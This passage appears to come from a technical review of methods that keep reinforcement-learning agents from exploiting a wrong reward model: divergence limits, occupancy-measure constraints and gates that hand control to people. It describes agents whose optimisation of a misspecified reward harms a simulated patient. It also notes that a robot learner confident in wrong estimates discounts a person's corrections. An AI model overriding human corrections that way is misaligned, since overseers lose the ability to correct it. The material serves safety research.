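The policy in the middle row has the highest lower bound. An agent that maximises the bound would use C a little too often but still improve on the baseline, even though the reward model's estimate for C is wrong and has high confidence. The χ² divergence is much more sensitive than the KL divergence to actions that the baseline rarely takes. In the earlier heavy-tailed example, the three policies have KL divergences of 0.15, 0.0003 and 0.03, but their χ² divergences are about 100,000, 100 million and 1 trillion.

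The guarantee depends on the baseline. If the baseline chose all three actions equally often, the correlation would be −0.79 and the theorem would not apply. To measure r, a designer needs accurate judgments of at least a sample of the baseline's behaviour. The designer can't use ratings from the teacher who sees only the log, because they could agree perfectly with the reward model and still be wrong. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that a policy with a positive lower bound exists, and it requires finite standard deviations, which some heavy-tailed rewards don't have.

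### Testing the chi-squared limit

When an agent takes many steps, limiting how far its action probabilities move from a baseline policy's can fail to prevent harm. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, the measured reward put too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gave slightly less insulin than the baseline at each step had similar action probabilities, but the patient's blood glucose gradually moved far outside the healthy range. A limit on occupancy measures constrains the glucose levels directly. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no limit on action probabilities alone can give a general lower bound on the true improvement.

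Occupancy measures are hard to calculate, so their algorithm trains a second network to distinguish the new policy's behaviour from the baseline's and uses its output to estimate the divergence. They tested it in five environments, with five runs per setting. The table shows the median true reward, and higher numbers are better:

| Environment | Baseline | No limit | KL limit on actions | χ² limit on states and actions |
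|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Tomato-watering grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

Without a limit, every policy became much worse than the baseline, but with the χ² limit on states and actions, every policy improved on it. The advantage over the usual KL limit was largest in glucose control and on the grid. The choice of divergence mattered less than what was limited. In the pandemic simulation, for instance, a KL limit on states alone reached −10.24, better than either χ² version.

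For a language model that writes a single response, the occupancy measure is the same as the action distribution, so only the change from KL to χ² could help. The difference, 16.94 against 16.81, is small compared with the variation between runs, and the researchers used a larger reward model in place of human judgment. They also compared each method at its best setting, which they could identify only because they knew the true reward. A designer without that knowledge might choose a worse setting, although the χ² limits on occupancy worked over a wider range of settings.

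### Returning control to the person

An agent can hand control to a person when it gets into difficulty, instead of predicting where its reward is wrong. Uncertainty is a common trigger, but it misses errors the agent is confident about. An agent that asks for help whenever a standard deviation exceeds 0.2 would have asked about C when C's standard deviation was 0.40, but would not ask now that it is 0.05.

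In *Policy Optimization under Imperfect Human Interactions with Agent-Gated Shared Autonomy*, Xue, An and Yan found this problem in a driving simulator. At one moment when the car was pointing in a dangerous direction, a gate based on uncertainty was unlikely to trigger a request for help. They explain that dangerous regions can become familiar after a few visits, which lowers the uncertainty but not the danger. Another gate, trained to imitate people's decisions to intervene, triggered a request when the car was safe.

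In their method, AGSA, a separate "gating agent" learns when to call the person:

1. The gating agent hands over control for a few steps, usually four.
2. The person states whether the handover was necessary, and whether this stretch of their own driving was better than the previous one.
3. The gating agent learns from both answers. The driving agent receives −1 for the action just before a handover and 0 for its other actions, and does not learn from the person's driving.

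AGSA thus tolerates poor driving by the person but assumes that their judgments are accurate. Xue and colleagues argue that comparing two attempts is easier than driving well. Their guarantee for the trained driving agent is

agent's return ≥ person's return − 4e / (1 − γ)²

where e is the largest error in the learned reward for any state and action. With γ = 0.99 and e = 0.01, the allowance is 400. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no return can exceed 100, so the guarantee has no practical force. It also requires a small error everywhere, while the correlation that Laidlaw and colleagues require concerns only the baseline's behaviour.

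Students with little or no experience of the simulator tested AGSA while the controls had random delays. It needed their attention for 7,900 of 20,000 steps, while methods in which people decided when to intervene needed it throughout. The trained car completed 40% of its test routes, compared with 19% for the best alternative. But its average safety cost was also higher, at 5.78 per episode against 3.90 for that alternative. Each result comes from only three runs.

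In separate experiments, artificial teachers controlled simulated robots at different levels of skill, but their preferences came from the true reward. The results therefore show that AGSA works even when the teacher controls the robot poorly, but not what happens when the teacher's preferences are wrong.

*OHP-RL* (2026) describes a robot learner that relies more on its own judgment. When a person intervenes, the learner estimates the value of the person's action and of the action its own policy would take. It follows the person closely only if the person's action has the higher estimate. This protects the robot from outdated or mistaken corrections as long as its value estimates are right. If the robot is confident in wrong estimates, it will give little weight to a person who is trying to correct them.

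Asking again also helps only if the new answer is based on better information. A teacher who looks at the same incomplete log will probably make the same judgment. Lang and colleagues suggest combining feedback on partial observations, which is easier to collect, with some feedback on everything the agent did, or letting the teacher question the agent about what she could not see. A designer can choose the cases for full inspection at random, so the choice does not depend on the agent's uncertainty. If 10% of the logs conceal a failure, 20 random inspections have an 88% chance of finding at least one.
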